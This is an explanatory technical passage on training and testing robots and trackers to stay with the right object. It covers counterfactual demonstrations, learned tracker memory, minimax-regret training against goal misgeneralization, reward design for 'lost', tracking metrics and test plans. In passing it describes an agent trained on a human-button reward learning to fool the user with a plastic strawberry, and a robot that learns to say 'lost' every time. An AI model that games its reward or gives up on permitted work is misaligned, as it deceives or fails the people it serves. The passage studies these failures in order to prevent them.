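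Harder training examples don't always give better results. When Hermans and colleagues searched the whole collection for hard triplets, the score was 61.4 at a margin of 0.2 but only 16.6 at 0.1, and training took 20 hours instead of 7. The hardest examples include many outliers, which can stop the network from learning what is normal. But *Looking GLAMORous* (2020) warns that easy examples of vehicles teach only coarse features such as colour, type or model, which wouldn't help a taxi tell one silver car from another of the same model.

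Exact duplicates don't belong in this training. A picture of a duplicate cup is on average as close to the anchor picture as another picture of the original cup is. The average loss therefore can't fall below the margin unless the network uses something other than the cup, such as the kettle beside it.

### Changing the request or moving the object

Robots can often learn to complete demonstrated tasks without using the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. *Counterfactual demonstrations* make the instruction matter by changing the request in the same scene, or by moving the object and keeping the request the same. The table shows which rules a robot could learn and still succeed.

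| What the robot might learn | Ordinary demonstrations | New request, same scene | Same request, object moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the usual place in this scene | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go to the named object's usual place | Works | Works | Fails |
| Find the object people always request in this scene | Works | Fails | Works |
| Find the named object | Works | Works | Works |

A robot therefore needs both kinds of change in its training. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. Zhang and colleagues, who studied where robot arms first close their grippers, also tested a model trained with a method called APT. It reached newly requested objects more often than the standard Pi-0.5 did (50.1% vs. 44.6% of the time), but it reached moved objects less often (54.9% vs. 62.6%).

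*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) fine-tuned the robot model Pi-0.5 on demonstrations of new requests in familiar scenes. Success on a single new task rose from 3.75% to 90%, but a robot trained on only one task doesn't need to use the instruction. On five new tasks, success rose from 0% to 28%. When demonstrations of 40 ordinary tasks were mixed in, success on the new tasks reached only 4%. The ordinary tasks may have brought back the shortcut of ignoring the instruction, but the number of training steps was also unchanged, so the model was trained on each new demonstration only about a seventh as often.

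Recording new demonstrations is expensive, so Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generated them from existing recordings. Where a robot had turned right into a hallway, for example, a VLM might suggest "go to the door on the left", and a simpler program that follows commands like "turn left" would supply the movement. On a real robot arm, adding this data doubled the success rate when there were distractors and made little difference when there weren't, as one would expect if the gain came from following the instructions. But human judges found only about 70% of the new instructions correct, and some of the generated movements would probably have caused a collision. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) avoids generating movements by asking only for new combinations of skills that people have already demonstrated.

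In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) also trained an agent without recording new movements. They paired existing recordings with the wrong instructions, trained a network to give these pairs low scores, and used the scores as part of the agent's reward. Success rose from 19% to 51% in tests that moved the grocery items and from 10% to 26% in tests that changed the request, but it fell from 89% to 80% in tests that altered the objects themselves.

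Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain on a real robot in *PerturBot*. They edited distractors into the robot's wrist-camera images, wrote more specific instructions, and added segments of failed or random movement, labelled with what the robot actually did. Success at putting a named object in a named container rose from 42% to 84% over 50 layouts. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised success only to 48%, which fits the observation in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) that more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

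The distractors' placement mattered. When they could appear anywhere, including in the gripper's path, success was 40%, slightly worse than with no distractors, because the recorded movement no longer fit the edited picture.

Liu and colleagues also have a check that doesn't require the robot to move. They make some edits that should change the planned movement, such as naming another object, and others that shouldn't, such as rewording the request. Let S be the share of the required change that the robot makes, and R how much its plan changes when it shouldn't. The score is

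2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A robot with S = 0.6 and R = 0.2 scores about 0.69. A robot that ignores its input scores 0 because, although it avoids unneeded changes to its plan, it also never makes the needed ones. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided shortcut failures on the real robot, and 0.31 with ordinary task success.

In these experiments, the words were enough to identify the target. For the father's cup, the counterfactual has the same three cups, but the woman points at a different one.

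### Supervising the steps in between

Engineers can also train an agent to output a box, mask, track or planned path before it acts. With a box, the training loss might be

L = L_action + λ × L_box

where λ sets how much the box counts. The person-following system ReferTrack did much worse without something similar, its choice of a numbered box and its history of past boxes.

But a correct box doesn't guarantee a correct movement. If the cup never moves in training, the robot can reduce both terms of the loss to zero by drawing the box correctly and reaching for the usual place. Zhang and colleagues found much the same problem in Pi-0.5, which had no such box. Changing only the object's name altered the model's internal image data 1.6 to 1.9 times as much around the named objects as elsewhere, so the name was connected to the right parts of the picture, but the arm still mostly went to the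 old place. When the researchers blocked the direct route from the words to the movement, successes with moved objects rose from 15 to 81 out of 200 episodes.

Supervising the box is therefore most likely to help in a new kitchen if the box is still correct there and the arm has to use it to choose where to go. Guidance without retraining can strengthen the arm's reliance on the box but can't create it. A box also carries over more easily than a recorded path, which is wrong as soon as the cup moves. None of these outputs helps if the perception behind them fails in the new setting. The model that learned to write out coordinates for the shell game did well on computer-generated videos but performed at chance on real ones.

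Labelling takes the most effort. A tracker can draw the boxes automatically, but if it switches cups halfway through a video, the robot learns to switch cups too.

### Learning what to remember

Engineers have mostly written trackers' memory rules by hand. Čížek, Straka and colleagues (2026), in *SAM3RL*, used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward, to find a rule for SAM 3. They left the tracker itself unchanged and added a small network, the *controller*, to manage its seven memory slots:

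1. SAM 3 marks the target in a new frame and makes a memory of the result.
2. The controller receives the age, confidence, appearance and shape data for this memory and the seven stored ones.
3. It deletes either the new memory or any one of the stored ones except the opening frame.

During training, the controller's reward for each frame is r = q − b. The score q is the overlap (IoU) between SAM 3's mask and the correct one, or 1 if the target is absent and SAM 3 correctly marks nothing. The baseline b is what SAM 3 scores on that frame with its own memory rule. If the mask scores 0.8 where the baseline is 0.5, the reward is 0.3. Subtracting b stops easy videos from producing high rewards whatever the controller does. Training also adds up the rewards from later frames, so the controller can get credit for keeping a view of a car in memory that becomes useful only when the car comes out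 from behind a lorry.

SAM3RL trained in about 24 hours on four H200 GPUs and scored best on 10 of 12 benchmarks. On VOTS2026, it raised SAM 3's quality score from 66.4 to 70.0. On MOSEv2, it raised the score from 59.8 to 60.9, while every hand-written rule lowered it. On DiDi, the collection chosen for its distractors, the score rose only from 71.4 to 72.0.

About half of SAM3RL's improvement comes from its update schedule rather than from learning. It updates its memory about five times a second instead of on every frame. When Čížek and colleagues gave SAM 3's own memory rule the same schedule, its score rose by an average of 1.4 points over seven benchmarks, compared with 2.9 for SAM3RL.

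The learned rule keeps older frames than SAM 3 does and stores more new ones when the target moves or changes appearance. It also rejects many of the frames in which SAM 3 is most confident. But the controller receives only SAM 3's outputs, so it may not detect when SAM 3 switches to another car with high confidence.

### Training where the goal and its proxy come apart

To write counterfactual demonstrations, engineers have to know which shortcut they want to prevent. *Minimax-regret training* instead has a program search for scenes that expose a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain it in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) with the example of a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a *proxy*, a goal that normally leads to the same behaviour as the intended one.

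Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner falls short of the best possible average reward by at most 0.01. If training stops once the agent is that close to the best average, training can produce this mouse.

An agent's *regret* in a maze is the best reward anyone could get there minus the reward the agent gets. Minimax-regret training looks for the agent whose worst regret is smallest:

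minimise, over agents, the maximum over mazes of (best reward − agent's reward).

In practice, a second program keeps finding mazes where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. For the mouse that goes to the corner, these are the mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. Picking the mazes with the lowest rewards wouldn't work as well, because the program could keep choosing mazes where the cheese is unreachable. No agent can get any reward in those mazes, so the regret is zero too.

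Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the minimax-regret optimum will also be within ε of the best possible average reward on any mix of these mazes. Real training only approximates this. In two of their three simulated games, ordinary training learned the right goal only once the proxy failed in about 10% of the training mazes. In the third, it needed 1%. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based version learned the right goal when the proxy failed in 1% of the mazes. The strongest version, which could edit mazes and calculate the best possible reward exactly, learned it in all three games even when the proxy failed in only one training maze in 100,000.

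Engineers usually can't calculate the best possible reward, so they estimate it, for example from the agent's best result so far. In a game with keys and chests, the version that edits mazes did worse than ordinary training when it relied on this estimate. The agent rarely did well by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimate made its regret there look small.

The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual scenes it searches for. A simulator can provide one for the cup, because it tracks which of three identical cups the woman pointed at, however much her son shuffles them. For the strawberry, a correct reward isn't feasible if the reward is User2's button. An honest agent would then have high regret whenever a plastic strawberry could have fooled her, so this training would teach it to fool her.

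### Rewarding "lost" and "not present"

A fetching robot should answer "lost" when it can't tell which cup is the woman's, and "not present" when it has good evidence that her cup isn't there. If every training request has a cup to fetch, the robot is never rewarded for either answer.

SAM3RL's reward counts a correct report of absence as a success. But when the target is visible, an empty mask and a mask on the wrong object both score zero, so the reward doesn't train the controller to output an empty mask rather than follow the wrong car. The kitchen robot needs a reward that penalizes fetching the wrong cup more than reporting "lost". For example, it could get 0 for the right cup or a correct "not present", −1 for "lost", and −10 for the wrong cup or an incorrect "not present". It would then do best to fetch a cup only if it is at least 90% sure that the cup is the right one, the same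 threshold as for asking a question.

With these rewards, the robot may learn to give up. Early in training, it might pick the right cup only 30% of the time. Fetching then averages −7 and saying "lost" only −1, so it learns to say "lost" every time. It never gets the practice that might have raised its accuracy to 95%, and its average for fetching to −0.5. Engineers can avoid this by first using demonstrations to teach it to fetch, then adding the rewards. They also need to limit how often the cup is absent in training, or "not present" becomes a safe guess.

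A robot can learn to notice failure without becoming too cautious. Liu and colleagues found that when a robot's gripper closed on nothing, the robot lifted it anyway in 82% of trials before retraining and 24% after. When the gripper did hold an object, the robot lifted it 94% of the time before retraining and 92% after. The retraining used relabelled failed attempts, but it didn't teach the robot to try again because nobody had recorded how to correct those failures.

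### A recipe for the cup-fetching robot

The robot should learn to recognise cups before it learns to fetch them, and it should be fairly good at fetching before it gets a reward for saying "lost". Engineers should repeat the earlier checks after each step, since a gain in one ability can come with a loss in another.

1. Train the re-identification network on triplets of similar cups, leaving out exact duplicates. To check it, fix the threshold and then measure how often it accepts the right cup and how often it accepts a similar one, using cups it has never seen.
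2. Train the robot to draw a box around the requested cup, or to output "none", before it moves. The examples should include the woman pointing at each of the three cups in turn, and scenes where her cup is missing. If only her finger moves, the box should move with it.
3. Train the arm with changed requests and moved cups, and let it choose where to go only from the box. As a check, an engineer can put the box around a different cup by hand. The gripper should go to that cup.
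4. Train the tracker's memory controller on videos of similar cups changing places. On new videos, it should make fewer swaps than the tracker's own rule does at the same update rate. The engineer should count lost targets separately.
5. Put the parts together in a simulator and let a program search for scenes with high regret, such as one where the son's cup stands in the usual place. In scenes held back from this training, the robot should succeed about as often when the usual place is misleading as when it isn't.
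6. Add the rewards for "lost" and "not present". Then measure how often the robot gives up when it has followed the woman's cup without a break, and how often it brings a cup when hers is in the dishwasher. If her son shuffled the three identical cups while the robot was charging, it should say "lost".

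## Testing whether an agent stays with its object

The finished robot may not be staying with the woman's cup, even if each part passed its checks during training and the robot has brought the right cup a few times. It might instead be going to the cup's usual place, taking the nearest white cup or guessing, and with three cups a guess is right a third of the time. A tester can tell these explanations apart by changing the kitchen so that they lead to different results.

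### Seven interventions

| What the tester does | Right response | Failure it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves her cup to a new spot before she points | Fetch it from there | The arm reaches for the usual spot |
| Puts her cup in a similar cup's usual place, and that cup in hers, before she points | Fetch hers | The robot takes whatever stands in the usual place |
| Takes her cup out of the room while the robot watches | "Not present" | The robot brings a substitute |
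| Leaves every cup in place while she points at a different one | Fetch the new one | The robot does the scene's usual task |
| Slides her cup past a double in full view | Stay with hers | The tracker swaps the two |
| Hides her cup behind a box, then brings it back turned round and full of coffee | Fetch it | The robot relies too much on the cup's old appearance |
| Replaces her cup with an exact copy while the camera is off | Depends on the evidence | Overconfidence after a gap, or a clue in the test itself |

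The tester has to know which cup is which even when the robot can't tell. A simulator tracks this automatically. In a real kitchen, the tester can write a number under each cup, then train a small network to tell the cups apart in the robot's pictures. If the network does better than chance, the robot might also be able to tell them apart.

Each trial that changes a condition needs a matching trial that is the same in every other way. Earlier studies had concluded that objects are harder to track in video from a head-worn camera, but they had compared videos of different objects in different settings. *Is Tracking really more challenging in First Person Egocentric Vision?* (Dunnhofer, Manigrasso and Micheloni, 2025) used 544 pairs of videos that showed the same activity from a head-worn and a fixed camera at once. Trackers did worse on the head-worn video by about 9 points out of 100 on average,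 mostly because the target disappeared from view. In stretches where the target stayed visible, the gap shrank, and trackers based on SAM 2 did slightly better with the head-worn camera. A tester should therefore score the stretches where the target stays visible separately.

### When the robot had no evidence of the exchange

Suppose that after the woman points at her cup, the tester blocks the robot's camera for two seconds and swaps the cup for an exact copy. The robot makes the right decision if it brings the copy, even though the copy is the wrong cup. A robot that refused would also have to refuse whenever the camera was blocked for two seconds and nothing was swapped, because it would have the same evidence.

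The right response depends on how often cups change places during such a gap. With the rewards suggested for training, the robot should fetch a cup only if it is at least 90% sure it has the right one. If somebody swaps the cup in one out of 100 short gaps, the robot can be 99% sure, so it should bring the cup and mention that it lost sight of it for two seconds. But if it has been charging for an hour, and people move the cups in half of such hours, it should say "lost", even if nobody touched them this time.

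The tester should run these trials in pairs that differ only in whether the exchange takes place. In a simulator, both versions produce the same images, so a robot with the same random seed must do the same thing in both. If the robot acts differently, the scene contains a clue, such as a slightly different shadow. Another version should include a clue on purpose, such as the camera coming back on as the son walks away carrying a white cup. The robot should then ask.

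If the agent delivers a copy and had no clue that it was the wrong cup, the result belongs in a separate column, as neither a success nor a tracking error. The woman still doesn't have her father's cup, but a better tracker wouldn't help, so a high count of these results is a reason to put a chip on the cup.

### Separating choice from handling

InstructMove scored reaching an object and lifting it separately. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) similarly separates finding a target from centring it, for a robotic endoscope whose target starts outside its view. Subtracting the successes at each stage from the attempts that reached it gives the number of failures at that stage. In one comparison on dry model organs, the endoscope missed the target in 2 of 18 attempts and centred it in the other 16. On wet ones, it missed the target in 5 of 18 attempts and failed to centre it in 2 of the other 13. The wet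 models therefore had three more failures at finding the target and two more at centring it.

For the cup, the tester also has to distinguish taking the wrong cup from taking none. The simplest way is to record which cup the gripper touches first, and then whether the robot delivers it:

choice = trials in which it touches her cup first / all trials with her cup present

handling = deliveries of her cup / trials in which it touches her cup first

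Suppose a robot touches her cup first in 90 of 100 trials and delivers it in 63. Its choice score is 90% and its handling score is 70%, so it needs a better grip. Another robot touches her cup first in only 66 trials and also delivers it in 63. Both succeed 63% of the time, but the second robot is much worse at choosing.

A test should count only the agent's first choice, because a robot choosing among three cups will always succeed within three attempts if it tries each in turn. In *LEAF* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50.0% of 120 cases at the first attempt and in 86.7% within three. Retries are still useful for finding out whether an agent notices its mistakes.

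Deployment standards can also miss cases where a robot chooses the wrong object. *ROBOGATE* (2026) requires a grasping robot to meet five criteria at once, including a grasp success rate of at least 92% and no collisions, but none of the five separately measures how often the robot picks the wrong object.

### What MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA measure

If the robot takes the wrong cup, its tracker may be at fault. Trackers that follow several objects give each one a label, which the tester can compare with the true identities. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) defines a new tracking score and compares it with older ones.

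*MOTA* counts missed objects (FN), detections of things that aren't there (FP) and identity switches (IDSW). A switch occurs when an object's label differs from the one it had when the tracker last detected it. With D as the number of true objects, added up over all frames,

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / D.

*IDF1* pairs each object with one label for the whole video, choosing the pairing that gives the best score. IDTP is the number of detections that fit this pairing. IDFN counts the times an object appears without its paired label, and IDFP counts the times a label appears without its paired object.

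IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

*HOTA* gives each correct detection c a score, A(c), for how well its object's whole path agrees with its label's whole path. The score is calculated from three counts. TPA is the number of detections with the same object and label as c, FNA is the number of times that object has another label or none, and FPA is the number of times that label is on another object or on nothing.

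A(c) = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

HOTA = √(sum of all A(c) / (TP + FN + FP))

Here TP is the number of correct detections. The full score averages this over 19 thresholds for how closely the boxes must fit, which makes no difference if the boxes are perfect.

Suppose a tracker detects two cups perfectly for 100 frames. The woman's cup has label 1 and her son's has label 2, but after frame 60 the tracker exchanges the labels. There are 200 detections and 2 identity switches, one for each cup:

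MOTA = 1 − 2/200 = 0.99

The best pairing for IDF1 is the original one. It fits 60 detections of each cup, or 120 in total, and the other 80 count as both IDFN and IDFP:

IDF1 = 120 / (120 + 40 + 40) = 0.60

For HOTA, each of the 120 detections up to frame 60 has A = 60 / (60 + 40 + 40) ≈ 0.429, and each of the 80 later detections has A = 40 / (40 + 60 + 60) = 0.25.

HOTA = √((120 × 0.429 + 80 × 0.25) / 200) = √0.357 ≈ 0.60

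Label 1 leads the robot to the son's cup and label 2 leads it to the woman's, so the robot takes the wrong cup whichever one it was meant to fetch. MOTA is still 0.99 because it compares each label only with the one before it, and so counts 80 wrong labels as two errors.

The timing of the exchange matters as well:

| When the labels change | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Frames with label 1 on her cup | Label 1 at the end |
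| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After frame 60 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60 | Wrong cup |
| After frame 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99 | Wrong cup |
| After frame 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 10 | Wrong cup |
| After frame 40, and back after frame 60 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 80 | Right cup |

The only tracker that ends on the right cup has the lowest MOTA. When the labels swap at frame 10, IDF1 is still 0.90 because it matches her cup to label 2 after the run is over, but the robot bound its goal to label 1 at the start and can't change that. *CAN* (2018) also points out that such identity scores don't show where or why the mismatches happen.

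For a fetching robot, the most useful measure is the share of trials in which the label it bound at the start is on the right object when the gripper closes. In the example, that share is zero after frame 60. For a taxi following a car, the most useful measure is the share of time the starting label is on the right car, with time on a wrong car counted separately from time spent lost. HOTA is still a good way to compare general-purpose trackers because it balances finding objects against keeping their identities.

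### How many trials are enough

If a robot's true rate of wrong choices is p, the chance that it makes none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the robot makes no wrong choice in 300 independent trials, the tester can claim an error rate below 0.99%, or about 1%. By the same formula, claiming a rate below 10% takes 29 trials without a wrong choice, and claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995.

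A robot's error rate has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing. A robot that takes the wrong cup once in 1,000 trials on average has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. A tester who wants to allow one mistake needs 473 trials to make the same claim, and has to decide that beforehand, because adding trials after a mistake until the result looks good makes the calculation invalid.

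Robot researchers rarely run this many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) covers 113 methods for controlling robot hands, and only 70 of the papers gave a trial count. Among those that gave a count for each real-world condition, the median was 15 trials. Fifteen trials without an error only rule out error rates above about 18%. Comparing two robots takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each robot.

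The trials must also be independent. An episode with 1,000 steps is still one trial, as *Physical AI* notes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) treats a whole run of factory jobs as one unit, because each job starts from the state the last one left behind. Suppose a tester uses 30 sets of cups ten times each, and the robot either always or never confuses the cups in a given set. Those 300 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, so a perfect record supports an error rate below about 10%, not 1%.

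### Why attacks need a different argument

The calculation applies only to situations like the ones in the test, and an attacker doesn't choose situations at random. Suppose the robot takes the wrong cup in one arrangement of the kitchen out of 10,000. A random set of 300 trials has a 97% chance of missing that arrangement, but an attacker who finds the arrangement can use it every time.

*Physical AI* describes programs that search a simulator for conditions in which a robot fails. They can find rare failures much faster than random trials. But the share of searched scenes in which the robot fails isn't its error rate, because the program chose those scenes for being difficult. A search that finds no failures may still have missed one.

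A claim about attackers therefore has to start from what they can do. For example, an attacker who wants to pass off a duplicate as a cup with an electronic chip has to move the chip, extract its key or relay its reply fast enough. Testers can then try each method. They should know how the defence works and be able to adapt their attacks to it, since one check on a drone's tracker caught 61% of the original umbrella attacks but only 3% of the redesigned ones.

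### How a test can mislead

Some tests contain giveaway cues, like the transparent cups in some of the shell-game videos. The tester can find these cues by removing information that the task should require. If the robot has to choose without seeing the woman's finger, it should pick her cup about a third of the time. A tracker that gets only the last frame of a shuffle should do no better. The tester can also mirror recorded videos, along with their answers, to catch a program that has memorised them or prefers one side. This works for the tracker, but mirroring the whole kitchen would also change how hard each cup is for the arm to reach.

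A robot can also score well because a scene has only one plausible target, as LIBERO-PRO showed. Every scene should have at least two objects the robot could fetch, with the target chosen at random. Leaving the request blank in some trials will show whether the robot can still identify the target from the scene alone.

If the test videos are public, a model may have trained on them. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) publishes its videos and questions but keeps the answers on a server. This stops a model from learning the official answers, but someone could still label the videos and train a model on them. Rendering new scenes after the robot's training has finished is safer.

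Tracking scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Bhat and colleagues used a box that never moves, which scored 24.6 out of 100 on 8-frame clips and 13.8 on 32-frame clips. The VLM Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.1 and 15.7, so on the longer clips it barely beat the stationary box, while specialist trackers stayed close to 80. Bhat and colleagues also measured how often a model's box hardly changed between frames. This happened 93% of the time for Cosmos-Reason2-8B, which scored 18.0 on the longer clips, so it had mostly stopped updating its box. The figure for Qwen3-VL-8B was 49%, which suggests that its box kept moving but drifted off the target.

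The people running the test can influence the result too. *Physical AI* recommends matching the starting positions, mixing the versions in random order and not telling the operators which version they are testing. The scoring may miss mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a drug trial with no recorded side effects proves little unless the researchers looked for them thoroughly. A tester can check the scoring by planting a few wrong deliveries and seeing whether the scorers catch them.

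Finally, results from a simulator may not carry over to the real world. Abuelsamen cites a robot that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones at the same task. A simulator could just as well overstate a robot's success, so the plan below also includes a real kitchen.

### A test plan for the cup-fetching robot

Before starting, the tester freezes the robot's software, writes down the pass marks and randomizes the order of trials. Each simulated trial has a newly rendered kitchen and three matching cups of a new design. Each real trial uses a different set of three matching cups. Nobody helps the robot, and the first cup its gripper touches counts as its choice.

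| Part | Trials | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check for giveaway cues | 90 simulated, with the woman's finger hidden and "lost" switched off | Touches her cup first 21 to 39 times |
| First six interventions | 300 simulated, 50 of each | Never touches a wrong cup |
| Choice | The 250 of these with her cup present | Touches her cup first at least 238 times |
| Absence | The 50 of these with her cup removed | Says "not present" at least 45 times, otherwise "lost" |
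| Handling | All of these in which it touches her cup first | Delivers at least 92%, with no collisions |
| Two-second gap | 50 simulated pairs, with and without an unseen exchange | Same action in both halves of every pair; fetches and mentions the gap in at least 45 |
| One-hour gap in a busy kitchen | 50 simulated | Says "lost" at least 45 times |
| Gap with a visible clue | 50 simulated | Asks or says "lost" at least 45 times |
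| Real kitchen | 60, ten for each of the first six interventions | Never touches a wrong cup; touches hers first in at least 45 of the 50 trials where it is present |
| Attack | Two people, one week, a written list of permitted tricks | No trick works, including new versions tried after each fix |

The choice mark is needed because a robot that always said "lost" would never touch a wrong cup. No errors in the 300 simulated trials supports an error rate below about 1% for that mix of interventions. The limit is about 6% for any single intervention, which has only 50 trials, and about 5% for the 60 real trials. These marks might be enough for a robot that handles cups, but one that carries medicine would need thousands of trials.

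If the robot fails and engineers fix it, the tester has to use new scenes, because the fix may work only on the old ones. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes recording which parts of a system each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. A new tracker would mean repeating the whole test plan, while new gripper pads would probably mean repeating only the handling and real-kitchen trials.
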